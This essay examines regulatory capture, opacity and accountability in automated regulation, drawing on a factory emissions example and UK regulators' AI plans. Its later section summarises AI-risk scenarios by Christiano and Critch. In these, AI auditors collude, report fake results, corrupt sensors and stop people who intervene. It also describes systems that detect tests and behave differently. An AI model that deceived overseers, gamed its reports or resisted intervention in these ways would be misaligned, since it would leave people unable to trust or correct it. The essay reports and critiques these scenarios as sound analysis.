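# Regulatory capture and opacity in automated regulation and enforcement

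## What automated regulation is, and what capture and opacity mean

Automated regulation is the use of software to set standards, to gather information on whether companies and people meet them, or to change the behaviour of those who fall short. Examples include a tax authority that uses computers to pick returns for audit and a city that fines drivers based on camera images. Regulated companies also use software to keep their books and to show regulators that they comply. One concern about automated regulation is opacity, which means that people may lose the ability to check how the system reaches its decisions. Another is that regulated companies, or the suppliers that build the regulator's software, may steer the system for their own ends. When regulated companies do this, it is usually called regulatory capture.

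### Three tasks

All regulation involves setting a standard, finding out what people are doing, and acting to bring their conduct into line. On a road, these tasks correspond to the speed limit, the radar gun and the fine. The legal scholar Karen Yeung based her concept of algorithmic regulation on this division. Ulbricht and Yeung (2021), in *Algorithmic regulation*, restate the concept as the sustained and intentional use of algorithmic decision-making to influence behaviour or manage risk. This definition excludes cases where algorithms order social life without anyone having planned it.

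Software can do each task in a modest or an ambitious way. It can apply a fixed limit that legislators chose, or adjust the limit as conditions change. It can check records of past events, or use them to predict who is likely to break the rule next. It can recommend a penalty to an official, or impose one itself. Two options for each of the three tasks make eight kinds of system, which leave very different amounts for a person to check. If the software applies a fixed limit to past records and only recommends a penalty, an official still has a rule to read, an event to investigate and a decision to make. If it adjusts the limit, predicts breaches and imposes penalties automatically, there may be no event to investigate, because the predicted breach has not happened yet. Automated enforcement is the part of automated regulation in which software detects a breach or imposes a penalty, whether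 or not a human reviews the result.

### One reading, from chimney to appeal

In a hypothetical case, a factory may emit no more than 200 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per cubic metre of exhaust, averaged over each hour. The limit is a proxy measure, a quantity that stands in for what the law is meant to protect, which here is the health of the people downwind. During one hour, a sensor in the chimney takes sixty one-minute readings. Fifty of them average 190, and the other ten, taken during a burner fault, average 310. The true average for the hour is 210, so the factory has broken the limit.

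At the chimney, a technician can test the sensor with bottled gas of known concentration, or an inspector can measure the same stream directly with a second instrument. By three o'clock the gas has gone, and anyone who wants to know what was emitted in that hour has only records to go by.

The company's software now averages the sixty minute readings into one hourly figure. It leaves out any minute flagged for maintenance, which is sensible because a sensor under calibration produces meaningless numbers. But a person or an automated routine has flagged the ten bad minutes, so the hourly figure becomes 190 and the company records a pass. That entry is part of what may be called regulatory bookkeeping, the records that firms and regulators must keep so that others can trace conduct to a responsible party. A careful reader can still catch the problem by checking whether a technician was really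 at the chimney at twenty past two, but only if the company has kept the minute readings and the maintenance log, not just the hourly averages.

An auditor hired by the company then checks the data. She can compare the hourly figures with the minute readings, and she can visit and take her own measurement, though that only shows how the sensor is working that day. If she notices the false flags and keeps quiet, that is collusion. She could also miss the breach in good faith because her audit software treats flags exactly as the company's does, perhaps because one supplier wrote both. This is a shared error. A regulator can guard against either problem with a back-check, in which it sends someone else to measure again at a sample of the plants she has already reported on.

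The regulator receives a file. Its software compares 190 with 200, records a pass and moves the factory down the list of plants to inspect. An official could ask for the minute-by-minute readings, but a pass gives her no reason to.

Suppose instead that the sensor has drifted and reads 210 when the true value is 190. The regulator's software detects a breach and drafts a fine, which goes either to an official for review or straight to the company. The official's review tests the reading's accuracy only if she looks at the evidence behind it, such as the calibration record, rather than just confirming that 210 is more than 200. On appeal, the company can demand the calibration history, hire an expert and put both before a tribunal, which can examine whatever records have been kept.

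A company has every reason to contest a fine it does not deserve, but nobody appeals against a mistaken pass. Nobody tells the residents downwind that an hour at 210 was recorded as 190. In practice, the last human check in the chain protects the company.

### Capture

The best-known statement of capture theory is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) by the Chicago economist George Stigler, although he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Stigler held that an industry as a rule acquires its regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An industry may want the state to use its power to coerce in four ways: to hand over tax money, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products, and prop up prices. Stigler thought that industries would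 usually prefer limits on new competitors to cash, because newcomers would arrive to share the cash.

Much of Stigler's evidence matches rules to interests. In the early 1930s American states set weight limits for trucks, and he found that the limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where railway hauls were longer (so that trucks threatened the railways less), and where more of the highways had a good surface. This is consistent with farmers and railways getting the rules they wanted. But the link with road surface is at least as good a sign of a public concern, as Stigler acknowledged, because heavy trucks wreck bad roads. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket, an online magazine from the University of Chicago, calls overclaiming the article's most notable weakness and gives the famous line about acquired regulation as the main example.

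Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a much stricter standard. On their definition, capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own interests, whether in the law or in its application. Anyone who alleges capture then has three things to show:

- an account of the public interest that is definite enough for evidence or argument to prove it wrong;
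- a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's;
- action by the industry, in pursuit of that shift, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Evidence that an industry benefited or had a motive is not enough to prove capture. Carpenter and Moss cite an 1892 letter in which the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, because the commission it had created would eventually adopt the railways' point of view. The letter proves only that one interested observer expected capture, though generations of scholars have quoted it as proof that capture occurred. By Stigler's count, the Civil Aeronautics Board had not admitted a new trunk airline since 1938. Carpenter and Moss think the board probably comes closest of the American cases to meeting their standard, but they still find proof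 of the industry's part elusive.

This is a demanding test, and Carpenter and Moss accept that it may miss some real capture. They argue that false diagnosis is currently the more common mistake. Carpenter notes in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013) that decisions that correlate with an industry's wishes can have innocent explanations, such as the industry's interest coinciding with the public's. The hardest part of the test is probably determining what the public interest is. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket taking it from statutes that a legislature has passed and the courts have upheld. That gives an investigator a standard to measure against, but it will not work where the industry had already captured the legislature.

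Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong when the public would be better off scrapping or replacing it. They also describe a form that Stigler's followers tended to neglect, *corrosive* capture, in which firms get the rules or their enforcement weakened. This form seems more likely in automated enforcement, because an extra tolerance or a longer list of excusable faults would be enough to weaken it.

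Three routes to capture need separating, because the remedies differ:

- *Material reward* covers campaign money and the prospect of a job in the industry. Threats of political or legal retaliation are its mirror image.
- *Dependence on the industry's information* arises when a regulator can learn what it needs to know only from the firms it oversees, a channel that experts on AI policy also described to Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*.
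- *Shared outlook*, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture, is the condition of officials who have come to think about problems as the industry does, possibly without noticing.

Some writers would not count the first route as capture. The law-journal article *Regulatory Capture* classes bribes, threats to deny reappointment and promises of later employment as corruption, which it treats separately. The broader definition of capture seems better here, since a regulator who loosens a rule for the industry steers it away from the public interest whether the motive is hope of a job or sympathy. But the broader definition must not lower the standard of proof. Officials and engineers can come to share a view because it is correct, and Carpenter and Moss require evidence of deliberate effort by the industry, whatever the route.

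Suppose the factory's regulator used to excuse two flagged minutes an hour and now excuses ten, after a trade association asked for the change. The association clearly influenced the regulator, and the factory benefits. To call this capture, one would have to show that the law meant to excuse only genuine maintenance, that ten minutes is well beyond what calibration needs, and that the regulator acted because of the association's efforts rather than facts about the sensors. If new sensors do take ten minutes to calibrate, the association gave the regulator accurate and useful information.

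Suppliers fit the definition less well. A company that writes the regulator's software may have no emissions of its own and may only want its contract renewed. Carpenter and Moss allow that interests other than the regulated industry can capture a regulator, and Ulbricht and Yeung note the state's growing reliance on private expertise in digital matters. But evidence that a supplier influences an agency is not evidence that a polluter does, or vice versa. The two kinds of influence overlap when the supplier also sells to the polluter.

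### Opacity

A decision is opaque to someone who has a duty or a right to check it but cannot find out how and why it was made. The same program can be clear to the engineers who wrote it and opaque to the tribunal that hears the appeal. In her work on machine learning, Jenna Burrell identified three sources of opacity, and later writers have added others. The first is secrecy, when a company or an agency withholds the workings to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming the system. The second is lack of technical skill, since most people cannot read code even when they have access to it. The third is the complexity of the method itself. A machine-learning system adjusts many numerical weights until its outputs fit the data, and the result may not correspond to any reason that a person, even one who built the system, could state.

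A court order can end secrecy and a hired expert can make up for missing skill, but neither does much about complexity. The source of the opacity may hardly matter to the person affected by a decision. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) finds that opacity from complexity and opacity from trade secrecy differ in law but have similar effects, because both keep people from seeing the reasons for a decision. Even an accurate decision then looks arbitrary. Where no one can explain each output, Abiri would accept substitutes: published principles for the system as a whole, short letters of reasons in serious cases, and a dependable way to have a decision reviewed.

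Abiri's subject is legitimacy, meaning whether people accept power as rightful, which is not quite the same as whether anyone can check it. A clear and courteous letter might satisfy the factory's owner while the figure of 210 remained wrong. Auditability means that someone independent can test a record or decision against the facts it is supposed to describe, and it can fail even when none of Burrell's three sources is present. The averaging program in the example is a few lines long. An auditor could read and fully understand the code and still not learn what happened on Tuesday, because nobody kept the minute-by-minute readings.

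Opacity also makes capture harder to prove or disprove. If the ten-minute tolerance is set in a configuration file with no record of who asked for it or why, an investigator cannot show the industry's intent, and an honest regulator cannot prove that it wasn't captured.

### Accountability

Accountability grew out of bookkeeping, and Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), keeps the old sense of giving an account to somebody. He defines it as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office, that has three stages. First, the actor must inform the forum about its conduct, and explain and justify it where things have gone wrong. Second, the forum must be able to question the actor, so that the two can debate the conduct. Third, the forum may pass judgement, after which the actor may face consequences. These consequences need only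 be possible, and they need not come from the forum itself. For example, an ombudsman who cannot punish anyone may still prompt a parliament to do so.

On this view, transparency alone does not amount to accountability, because it does not necessarily involve scrutiny by any particular forum. If a regulator publishes the full code of its enforcement system, readers can work out what the program would do with a given input, but not what the input was in a particular case, which version was running, or what settings the agency chose and why. Publication may therefore fail to provide even the information about conduct that accountability requires. It also does not oblige anyone to answer questions about the code or face consequences if a reader finds a mistake. Publication can still be valuable, since Bovens counts open government among the prerequisites of accountability, and an outside programmer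 may spot a fault that the agency missed. But for the factory's fine to be accountable, the agency would have to produce the readings and settings behind it, an official would have to defend them before the tribunal, and the tribunal would need the power to cancel the fine.

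## How far regulators have automated their work

As of the end of 2026, British regulators plan to use AI mostly for the second of the three regulatory tasks, finding out what firms are doing. Officials would still decide whom to punish. Some agencies have gone further and let software impose debts or penalties, and in a few cases the results were bad enough to lead to a public inquiry. A regulator can also announce a tool long before anyone uses it, so the stage a tool has reached matters as much as its purpose.

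### The Financial Conduct Authority

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates the conduct of roughly 35,500 firms, according to PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up*. In 2028 it will also begin supervising the anti-money-laundering controls of about 60,000 legal and accounting firms. In October 2026 its chief data, information and intelligence officer, Jessica Rusu, set out how it plans to handle its workload in *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*. The FCA intends to become an "agentic regulator" (National Law Review, 2026). An AI agent is a system that can take actions with some independence, such as searching a database and then drafting a letter about what it found.

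The FCA's most ambitious tool is an agent for monitoring wholesale markets, where financial institutions trade with one another. Many of these institutions must report their transactions to the FCA, which receives a billion rows of data a day. In June the chief executive, Nikhil Rathi (2026), said in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* that the FCA was "exploring" agentic AI as a "first responder" to speed up this monitoring and help tackle market abuse faster. By October the FCA was developing the agent to supervise about 9,000 small firms that report transactions and free supervisors for more complex work, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). Neither statement shows that the agent is in use, and Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision* describes the whole programme as a plan.

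The FCA is also building tools to oversee the 60,000 firms that arrive in 2028. Its work programme for 2026/27 includes software to speed up the authorisation of new firms, generative AI to review documents, and a trial of automated data-sharing in a test environment, according to Digital Watch's *FCA outlines AI-driven plan to modernise financial regulation*. The tool with a definite launch date is the much simpler Handbook API, which has let firms' software read the FCA's rulebook directly since August 2026. The API only changes how firms consult the rules, but the FCA is now working on similar connections for firms to send it data.

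### What people would still decide

*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) gives the fullest account of where this automation might lead. Sheldon Mills, an executive director whom the FCA's board asked to study AI in retail finance, recommended in July 2026 that the FCA build an "agentic supervisory model". At present, a firm works out what the rules require, assembles its evidence and sends in a return, which a supervisor reads and may question. In Mills's model, software agents would sort the returns, test the evidence against what supervisors expect, draft requests for more information and log unresolved issues.

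Other tools would compare complaints, prices and customers' outcomes across firms in near real time. Mills wants them because many firms now depend on the same AI models and data providers. If an update to a widely used model harms a handful of customers at each of fifty lenders, each lender may notice too little to act, but a regulator with data from all fifty could see the pattern.

Mills grades AI systems by the role they leave to people. In the two lowest grades, AI assists someone who directs the work. In the third, Consultant, it compares options and recommends one, and the person decides. In the fourth, Approver, it prepares an action that a person must authorise. In the fifth, Observer, it acts continuously within agreed limits while a person monitors the results. Mills wants the FCA to go as far as Approver but no further, and to leave all decisions on intervention and enforcement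 to human supervisors.

These were proposals, which the FCA's board was free to reject, according to the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026). *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the FCA has since said it is embedding six of the seven main recommendations in its live work. The exception is a public service for financial guidance, so the six include the supervisory model. This commits the FCA to the direction but does not mean that agents are already handling firms' returns.

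The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), a body of securities regulators, has published a toolkit with a similar scale. The toolkit is meant for supervising the AI that firms use, but its categories apply equally well to a regulator's own systems. A law firm's summary on Mondaq gives four levels of human involvement:

| Level | When the system's recommendation takes effect |
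|---|---|
| Human in control | Only if a person chooses to use it; the system cannot act on it alone |
| Human in the loop | When a person approves it |
| Human on the loop | Unless a person disapproves it |
| Human out of the loop | Without any human involvement |

If no official reviews a draft fine, it is still issued at the third level (human on the loop) but not at the second (human in the loop). Mills's Approver corresponds to the second level, so his limit would stop the FCA from penalising a firm without an official's approval. IOSCO warns that even a person who must approve each action may rely too heavily on the system's advice.

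However, both scales classify the actions that a system takes, and a surveillance agent usually takes no action. At the Approver level, Mills would have agents monitor continuously and escalate outliers to supervisors. When an agent finds nothing unusual about a firm, nobody has to approve that finding. Humans could therefore approve every penalty and still review almost none of the cases in which the agent finds nothing unusual.

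Suppose that 90 of the 9,000 small reporting firms are hiding abuse, and that the agent flags 200 firms, of which 60 are among the 90. Supervisors who investigate all 200 will learn that 30% of the flags were right, but nothing about the 30 guilty firms among the 8,800 that the agent passed. They would need to examine about 300 unflagged firms at random, on average, to find one of those 30. This is the same problem as the factory's mistaken pass, and a back-check on the agent would be an expensive way to solve it.

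The agent might still be an improvement. No team of supervisors could read a billion rows a day, and some of the 60 firms it caught might otherwise have escaped. Whether the FCA misses more or less depends partly on how it uses the time it saves. If supervisors stop visiting firms that the agent has passed, they lose a chance to find out what it misses.

The number of flags also depends on settings that someone has to choose. Mills says that the FCA will need to consider its tolerances and thresholds for what counts as material, so that closer monitoring doesn't discourage innovation, competition or reasonable risk-taking. The concern is legitimate, since an agent that queried every late trade report would waste everyone's time. But an industry that wanted weaker enforcement could use the same argument to have the threshold raised, as with the factory's ten-minute tolerance. Nothing in Mills's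 recommendation shows that firms have captured the process.

Mills's limit on autonomy is less clear when the regulator's agent queries a firm's agent directly. He would keep people responsible for the FCA's dealings with firms "outside agent-to-agent communication", and he also wants the FCA to automate routine, lower-risk processes. In principle, then, the FCA's software could request evidence from a firm, receive an answer written by the firm's software, and close the matter without anyone at the FCA or the firm reading it. Mills says that such exchanges would need audit and escalation protocols, and he leaves open whether the FCA should allow them widely or case by case. He also warns that firms that depend on common models might share errors, and the same danger seems to apply if the FCA's agent and a firm's agent run on the same model.

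Mills wants to replace some periodic returns with more continuous flows of data, which could make some checks easier. In the factory example, the regulator might receive every minute's reading as it was taken, so the company could no longer hide a bad ten minutes inside an hourly average. The regulator would still depend on the company's sensor and on how the company labelled each minute. Smaller firms might also stay on the older system for longer, because they may find it harder to supply structured data.

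### From a suspicion to a case

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) already uses software to look for bid-rigging, in which companies that are supposed to compete for a contract secretly agree who will win. Its Bid Rigging Intelligence Tool, built in-house, scans data on public tenders for suspicious patterns. The National Law Review also reports that the CMA's plan for 2026–27 includes agentic AI to detect harm to consumers and an "Internet Lab" that simulates a customer's journey through a website and captures evidence. The Serious Fraud Office is at an earlier stage and has committed to launching an AI roadmap.

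The CMA says that its technology complements established legal and economic analysis and does not replace it. In a suspected bid-rigging case, for example, two builders may take turns winning a council's contracts because they have made a secret deal, or because each bids low only when it has workers free. The pattern in the tenders is the same either way, so telling the two apart takes evidence from outside the tender data, such as messages between the builders.

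In *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law*, Rossi and Parkin (2026) asked nine practitioners in the European Union where in their work they would let software take over. All nine had direct experience of detecting deceptive design, meaning websites and apps that mislead or pressure users into choices that benefit the owner. The interviews took place between January and April 2025. Three of the practitioners worked at consumer protection agencies, three at data protection agencies, and one each at a policy-making organisation, a non-governmental organisation and a business.

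Regulators divide investigations between software and staff. To investigate online shops that tell every visitor "only two left in stock", for example, an agency can use software to visit thousands of shops, save time-stamped screenshots and pick out the ones with such messages. An official then has to find out who owns a suspect site and how much stock it really holds, which may take a formal request or even an unannounced inspection. A lawyer decides whether the message broke a particular provision. The agency may write to the shop to ask for a change, or fine it, and some agencies check later whether the message has come back.

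The practitioners welcomed software in the early stages mainly because they had too many sites to cover without it. One said that regulators "cannot fine 30,000 businesses even in 100 years". They can target only a few, and software can help them choose which. They also cared less about accuracy at this point, because they used a flag only to decide where to look. A false alarm would take up some of an official's time, and the business might never hear of it.

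Later on, there were several reasons not to rely on software. Some of the evidence isn't on the website, so even a perfect reading of the page cannot show whether the stock message is true. The law also doesn't classify deceptive designs as neatly as the researchers' catalogues do. A tool may recognise a countdown timer, but an agency can act only if the timer breaks a legal rule, which often depends on earlier court decisions. Finally, a company can challenge a fine, so the agency must be able to explain how it got each piece of evidence and let others check it. The practitioners doubted that output from a large language model would always stand up in court, partly because rules of evidence differ between EU countries.

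The officials disagreed about how good the models were. Two praised the models' reasoning. One was surprised when a language model found more possible deceptive designs than staff had found on the same websites, and thought many of its suggestions were worth pursuing. Others had seen models make things up, including a false report that a site had left out required information. None thought a legal process could rest on automated tools alone.

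Rossi and Parkin interviewed nine people, whom they found through personal contacts and recommendations, so the interviews cannot show what European regulators in general believe. The interviews took place in early 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so the complaints about made-up findings may have less force now. Better models would do little about the other two objections, because a shop's true stock would still be missing from its website and a court would still want to know how the agency had obtained its evidence.

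Even when experts make the final judgement, software still influences who gets investigated. One consumer protection official worried that agencies would pursue certain practices because "some tools may be easier to build than others". A missing "reject" button on a cookie banner is easy to detect automatically, while manipulation in a company's internal systems may leave no trace on the page. An agency that chose cases by what its tools detect could bring sound, carefully reviewed cases about buttons and never reach the worse offence. Some jurisdictions also require agencies to be open about how they select targets, so that they do not appear to single out a particular business.

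Firms can exploit the same weakness. Rossi and Parkin report that some businesses may block visits from government internet addresses or write their code in ways that are harder for software to read. If this works, the firm's conduct never reaches an expert for review. This is evasion rather than capture, because the firm has not influenced any official, but the public still loses the rule's protection.

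### Public registers

Most of what outsiders know about these tools comes from the agencies building them, or from law firms that summarise the agencies' announcements. Government bodies in the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands also publish registers of algorithms or AI systems they use, and the Dutch Court of Audit has examined individual algorithms.

An entry in a register is still the agency's own description, and a missing entry doesn't prove that no tool exists. Agencies also have a good reason to keep some details of enforcement tools secret. If the FCA published the threshold at which its market agent raised a flag, a dishonest trader could stay just beneath it. But the FCA could disclose other details without helping the trader much: whether the agent was on trial or in use, who had supplied it, which of its actions needed a person's approval, and how often someone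 examined a random sample of the firms it had passed. An independent auditor could confidentially inspect the threshold and the record of who had changed it.

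## The argument that automated regulation becomes impossible to check, and the replies

A regulator that doubts its software can send an inspector to examine a random sample of the firms the software has passed. This only helps if the inspector can tell which firms follow the rules. Some researchers who study the risks of AI argue that people will gradually lose this ability as AI systems come to design and run factories, markets and police forces. Regulators would then depend on records that nobody could test. Others reply that people can examine software more closely than they can examine officials.

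### Christiano's story

In 2021 the AI researcher Paul Christiano made the argument in a short story, "Another (outer) alignment failure story". Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people want. In an outer alignment failure, a system does what its training rewarded, but the reward was a poor measure of what people wanted. The story has six steps, and each depends on an assumption.

1. AI systems design factories, robots and investments that people can no longer evaluate, so people judge them by results, such as whether the products sell. The assumption is that AI works so well that any company or country that refuses it falls behind.
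2. Some of the results turn out to be fake. One factory colludes with the auditors who value its output, and reports revenue that doesn't exist. People penalise the systems whenever a fraud comes to light, add more sensors, and audit the auditors. For this to work, enough frauds must come to light for the systems to learn from them.
3. Drones become capable of theft, kidnapping and extortion that nobody can trace to a legal person. Governments respond with more cameras and elaborate bookkeeping, so that someone is liable for whatever a drone does. Christiano assumes a state competent enough to make this scheme work even though hardly anyone understands it.
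4. The scheme grows until it rests on dealings between autonomous corporations, automated regulators and automated police. People can see that it keeps them safe, but not how. They could still shut everything down and study it, but no country will do so while its rivals carry on. The assumption is that countries cannot agree to slow down together.
5. Warnings stop being useful. Some AI auditors always report that all is well. Others, trained to be more sceptical, always report a problem but cannot demonstrate it in terms that a person would understand. This assumes that AI complicates the world faster than it helps people to understand it.
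6. By now AI systems build the sensors, carry the data and audit the results, and their training has rewarded them for the absence of reported trouble. Eventually they corrupt the sensors and stop anyone who tries to intervene. The reports stay perfect while people end up dead or powerless. The assumption is that the systems pursue clean reports rather than the safety that people wanted the reports to measure.

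A clean report is a proxy measure, like the limit on the factory's nitrogen oxides. For most of Christiano's story, the systems get clean reports by preventing trouble, so the proxy works and people are safe. It fails once the systems can tamper with the reports without anyone ever finding out. Christiano mentions lobbyists who use AI to push new policies on regulators, and corruption in some fields, but the story would end the same way without either. No company has to want a weaker rule for this to happen, so it is not capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard.

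Christiano wrote that alignment is harder in this story than he expects, that society handles AI more competently, and that the outcome is still worse. He put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these and did not offer it as a forecast. The percentiles describe how far each assumption lies from his central guess, not the chance that the story comes true. He thought a messier failure was also likely, in which AI systems commit widespread fraud and theft much earlier and the institutions that should correct them collapse.

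The pace of change also matters a lot. Christiano guessed that 3 to 30 years would pass between the world becoming somewhat strange and runaway technological change. His story assumes roughly three years, which felt a bit fast to him. With more time, people could solve more of the problems as they arose, and AI could help.

The step about warnings seems the weakest. An AI auditor could presumably earn a large reward by exposing a plot to corrupt the sensors, yet in the story none does. When a reader asked why, Christiano answered that people would stop any plot that a system could explain to them. The plot in the story therefore has to look harmless even after someone has pointed out every problem with it, perhaps because it depends on interactions between machines that people can neither follow nor practically simulate. He counted this among the big ways the story is gloomier than his own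 default view.

The argument requires a harm that no honest expert, human or machine, could get a regulator to see in time, and complicated software alone doesn't establish one. The factory's ten false maintenance flags are not such a harm, since anyone who found them could explain them in a sentence.

### Competition without a culprit

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells a related story in several versions. Companies hand their management over to software because companies that don't do so fall behind. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with each other and form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. They flood the world with cheap goods and eventually use up the farmland, water and air that people need to live.

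Regulators fail differently in each version. In one, the companies switch from banks to digital currencies, so auditors lose the paper trail and learn little from the companies' accounts. In another, the banks automate too, and regulators demand more regular and detailed reports on what the companies spend and how society will benefit. But some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. The courts don't help either, because competition law is concerned with harm to consumers, who are getting bargains.

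Critch argues that competitive pressure leads to the same outcome whether managers automate before or after engineers, and whether banks adapt or disappear. If he is right, correcting one company's software would achieve little, because a less scrupulous competitor would take that company's business. He therefore also favors reducing the competitive pressure itself.

Christiano disagreed about the cause. He argued that a company whose software really served its shareholders could be just as automated and productive, and would use its wealth for their benefit. If the shareholders die, in his view, the software was badly misaligned. Critch had in mind software that keeps the board content with each decision, given the competition, while drifting away from what people need. Christiano considers that a textbook case of misalignment. The dispute is partly about what "misalignment" means, but it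 affects what a regulator should do. Christiano's view implies fixing the goals of the individual systems, whereas Critch thinks that institutions and oversight that restrain competition may sometimes be the more realistic remedy.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends the worry from companies to the main systems that society runs on. It argues that people could lose their influence over these systems through incremental progress in AI, without a sudden leap in capability or overtly hostile machines. In Christiano's story, by contrast, AI systems do seize control at the end, after years of developments that make this possible. In Critch's, boards and governments find that they lost control some time ago and cannot tell when.

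A critique of such accounts, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), points out that they all assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. This is a strong assumption about regulation, because a government may withdraw an automated system that visibly harms enough people. An account in which people lose power gradually has to explain why such corrections never have much cumulative effect. Christiano argues that visible harms do get corrected, which leaves only the invisible ones. Critch argues that the countries that correct the harms fall behind.

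Critch's account also shows how an industry can end up with weak rules without capturing anyone. If a government relaxes its reporting rules to attract companies, the companies may have done nothing to cause this. A company that threatened to leave unless the rules changed would come closer to Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture.

### When disclosure helps

In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) builds on Burrell's three sources of opacity and asks when disclosure would restore oversight. He distinguishes six forms of opacity and gives an example of each from an existing arrangement.

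| Form of opacity | Why overseers cannot see | Example | Would disclosure cure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | The owner keeps the workings secret | A commercial tool that predicts reoffending for American courts | Yes |
| Complexity | There is too much to review | More than 1,250 medical devices with AI, authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration | Partly |
| Regulatory | Standards bodies translate a law's broad terms into technical specifications | The EU's AI Act | Partly |
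| Epistemic | Nobody has a reliable way to measure the thing | AI capabilities, compared with nuclear material | No |
| Adversarial | The system detects a test and behaves differently | The UK AI Security Institute's tests of advanced models | No |
| Self-referential | The governed company designs, runs and interprets the checks | Voluntary safety commitments by AI developers | No |

The court tool, COMPAS, is a fairly simple statistical model. When a defendant challenged its use, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin could not verify the method because it was a trade secret. The court allowed judges to keep using the tool, but required written warnings about its limits and said that it must not determine a sentence. Anyone with statistical training could have assessed the model if the company had disclosed it. The same access would help much less with a system that can tell when it is being tested,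 since an evaluator with all its weights and training logs might still not know how it would behave in use.

By the end of Christiano's story, the systems being inspected also run the inspections, which makes the opacity both adversarial and self-referential. A milder version is already possible at the factory, where the company could own the sensor, set the maintenance flags and choose the auditor, and the regulator could accept the result. A law requiring the company to publish everything would then produce many documents, all from the company.

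Rost is inconsistent about epistemic opacity. In his table he classes it as something that disclosure or reform cannot reduce, but in his text he groups it with the forms that better institutions or information can reduce. For automated regulation the text seems more accurate, at least sometimes, because someone may invent an instrument to measure what nobody could measure before.

Rost's distinctions are more useful than the trend he draws from them, that opacity changes in kind as AI systems outgrow their overseers. He rated six arrangements on six criteria by himself, and one of the arrangements, nuclear inspection, serves only as an analogy. Of the other five, he rated the sentencing tools as strained or failing on three criteria, medical devices on one, the AI Act on three, the UK institute on four and the voluntary commitments on all six. Without the voluntary commitments there isn't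 much of a trend. They also combine the most capable systems with the weakest institution, so the ratings cannot show which of the two explains the poor result. He acknowledges these problems and offers the pattern as a hypothesis.

### Why software may be easier to check

American federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their latest inventory and classed 445 of them as high-impact. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that using AI could make government easier to oversee. He starts from the premise that people cannot observe how human officials reach decisions either. When a claims examiner refuses a disability benefit, she writes down her reasons, but nobody can verify that those reasons led to her decision, and psychological research suggests that she may not know herself.

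Judges usually cannot tell whether an agency's science is right, so courts have largely adapted by checking whether the agency followed procedure by compiling a record, giving reasons and answering objections. Justice John Paul Stevens said during deliberations over a pollution case, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Agencies have learned to produce documents that survive this review. By Caputo's account, the American government recently took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page preamble to change one number in an air-quality standard.

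Investigators can log what a program received and produced, run it again on the same case, and change one fact to see whether the result changes, which they cannot do with a human examiner. An official who refuses a licence to a foreign-born applicant may sincerely say that nationality played no part. If a program refused it, an investigator could change only the nationality on the form, run the program again, and repeat the test on 10,000 past applications. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argued similarly in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that, with the right legal requirements in place, algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect than it is among human decision-makers.

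A program that isn't given a person's nationality may still infer it from a name or a postcode, so an investigator testing whether nationality affects the decision has to choose which other facts to change along with it. She can at least run several versions of the case through the program, whereas an official can't decide the same case again with no memory of the first time.

A correction to a shared program also applies to every later case. If one of several thousand examiners is biased, an appeal may reverse a single refusal without changing how that examiner decides other cases. But a mistake in the program also affects every later case, whereas thousands of examiners would have made different mistakes.

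Caputo also expects audits to become cheap enough to cover every decision. In the market-surveillance example, a second AI system could re-examine all 8,800 firms that the first had passed, where supervisors could check only a sample. But it would probably miss the same 30 guilty firms unless it used different evidence, or at least analyzed the same trading data differently.

### The access these checks require

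As with the factory's fine, published code alone is not enough for these tests. An outsider also needs the version, settings and inputs behind a decision, and the permission and skill to run the program on altered inputs. She also needs some evidence from outside the system to compare with the results.

Caputo proposes that agencies keep a "Model and System Dossier" for every AI system they rely on in making rules or deciding cases. It would describe the system's purpose and data, how the agency tested it and monitors it, who can authorise changes, and what the supplier lets auditors see. A change log would record each new version and the reason for it. If an update significantly altered outcomes or reasoning, the agency would have to give notice and explain the change. For example, applicants would need to know if a retrained benefits model began to rely on medical evidence instead of work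 history.

Such a log would also give anyone investigating capture a date, a name and a stated reason to start from, though it would not reveal a private conversation between the factory's regulator and the trade association.

Suppliers have reasons to refuse this access, since an audit may expose the system's faults or trade secrets. Caputo recommends that agencies write into their contracts the right to audit the system and to switch suppliers. Courts could let a challenger's experts see secret material if they agree to keep it confidential. He suggests that governments may need to build their own systems for the most important functions.

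Courts would then presume the technical side of a decision to be reasonable if the agency had kept its dossier, tested its system and obtained independent verification, an approach Caputo calls "deference to audit". A challenger could still win by proving a specific flaw. The presumption would relieve judges of a task they cannot do, but it would make the auditors very powerful. If an auditor depended on the supplier for work, the presumption would protect the supplier's mistakes. Caputo would combine auditors inside the agency with outside government auditors and a central review of the systems that matter most, which would reduce the danger but not remove it.

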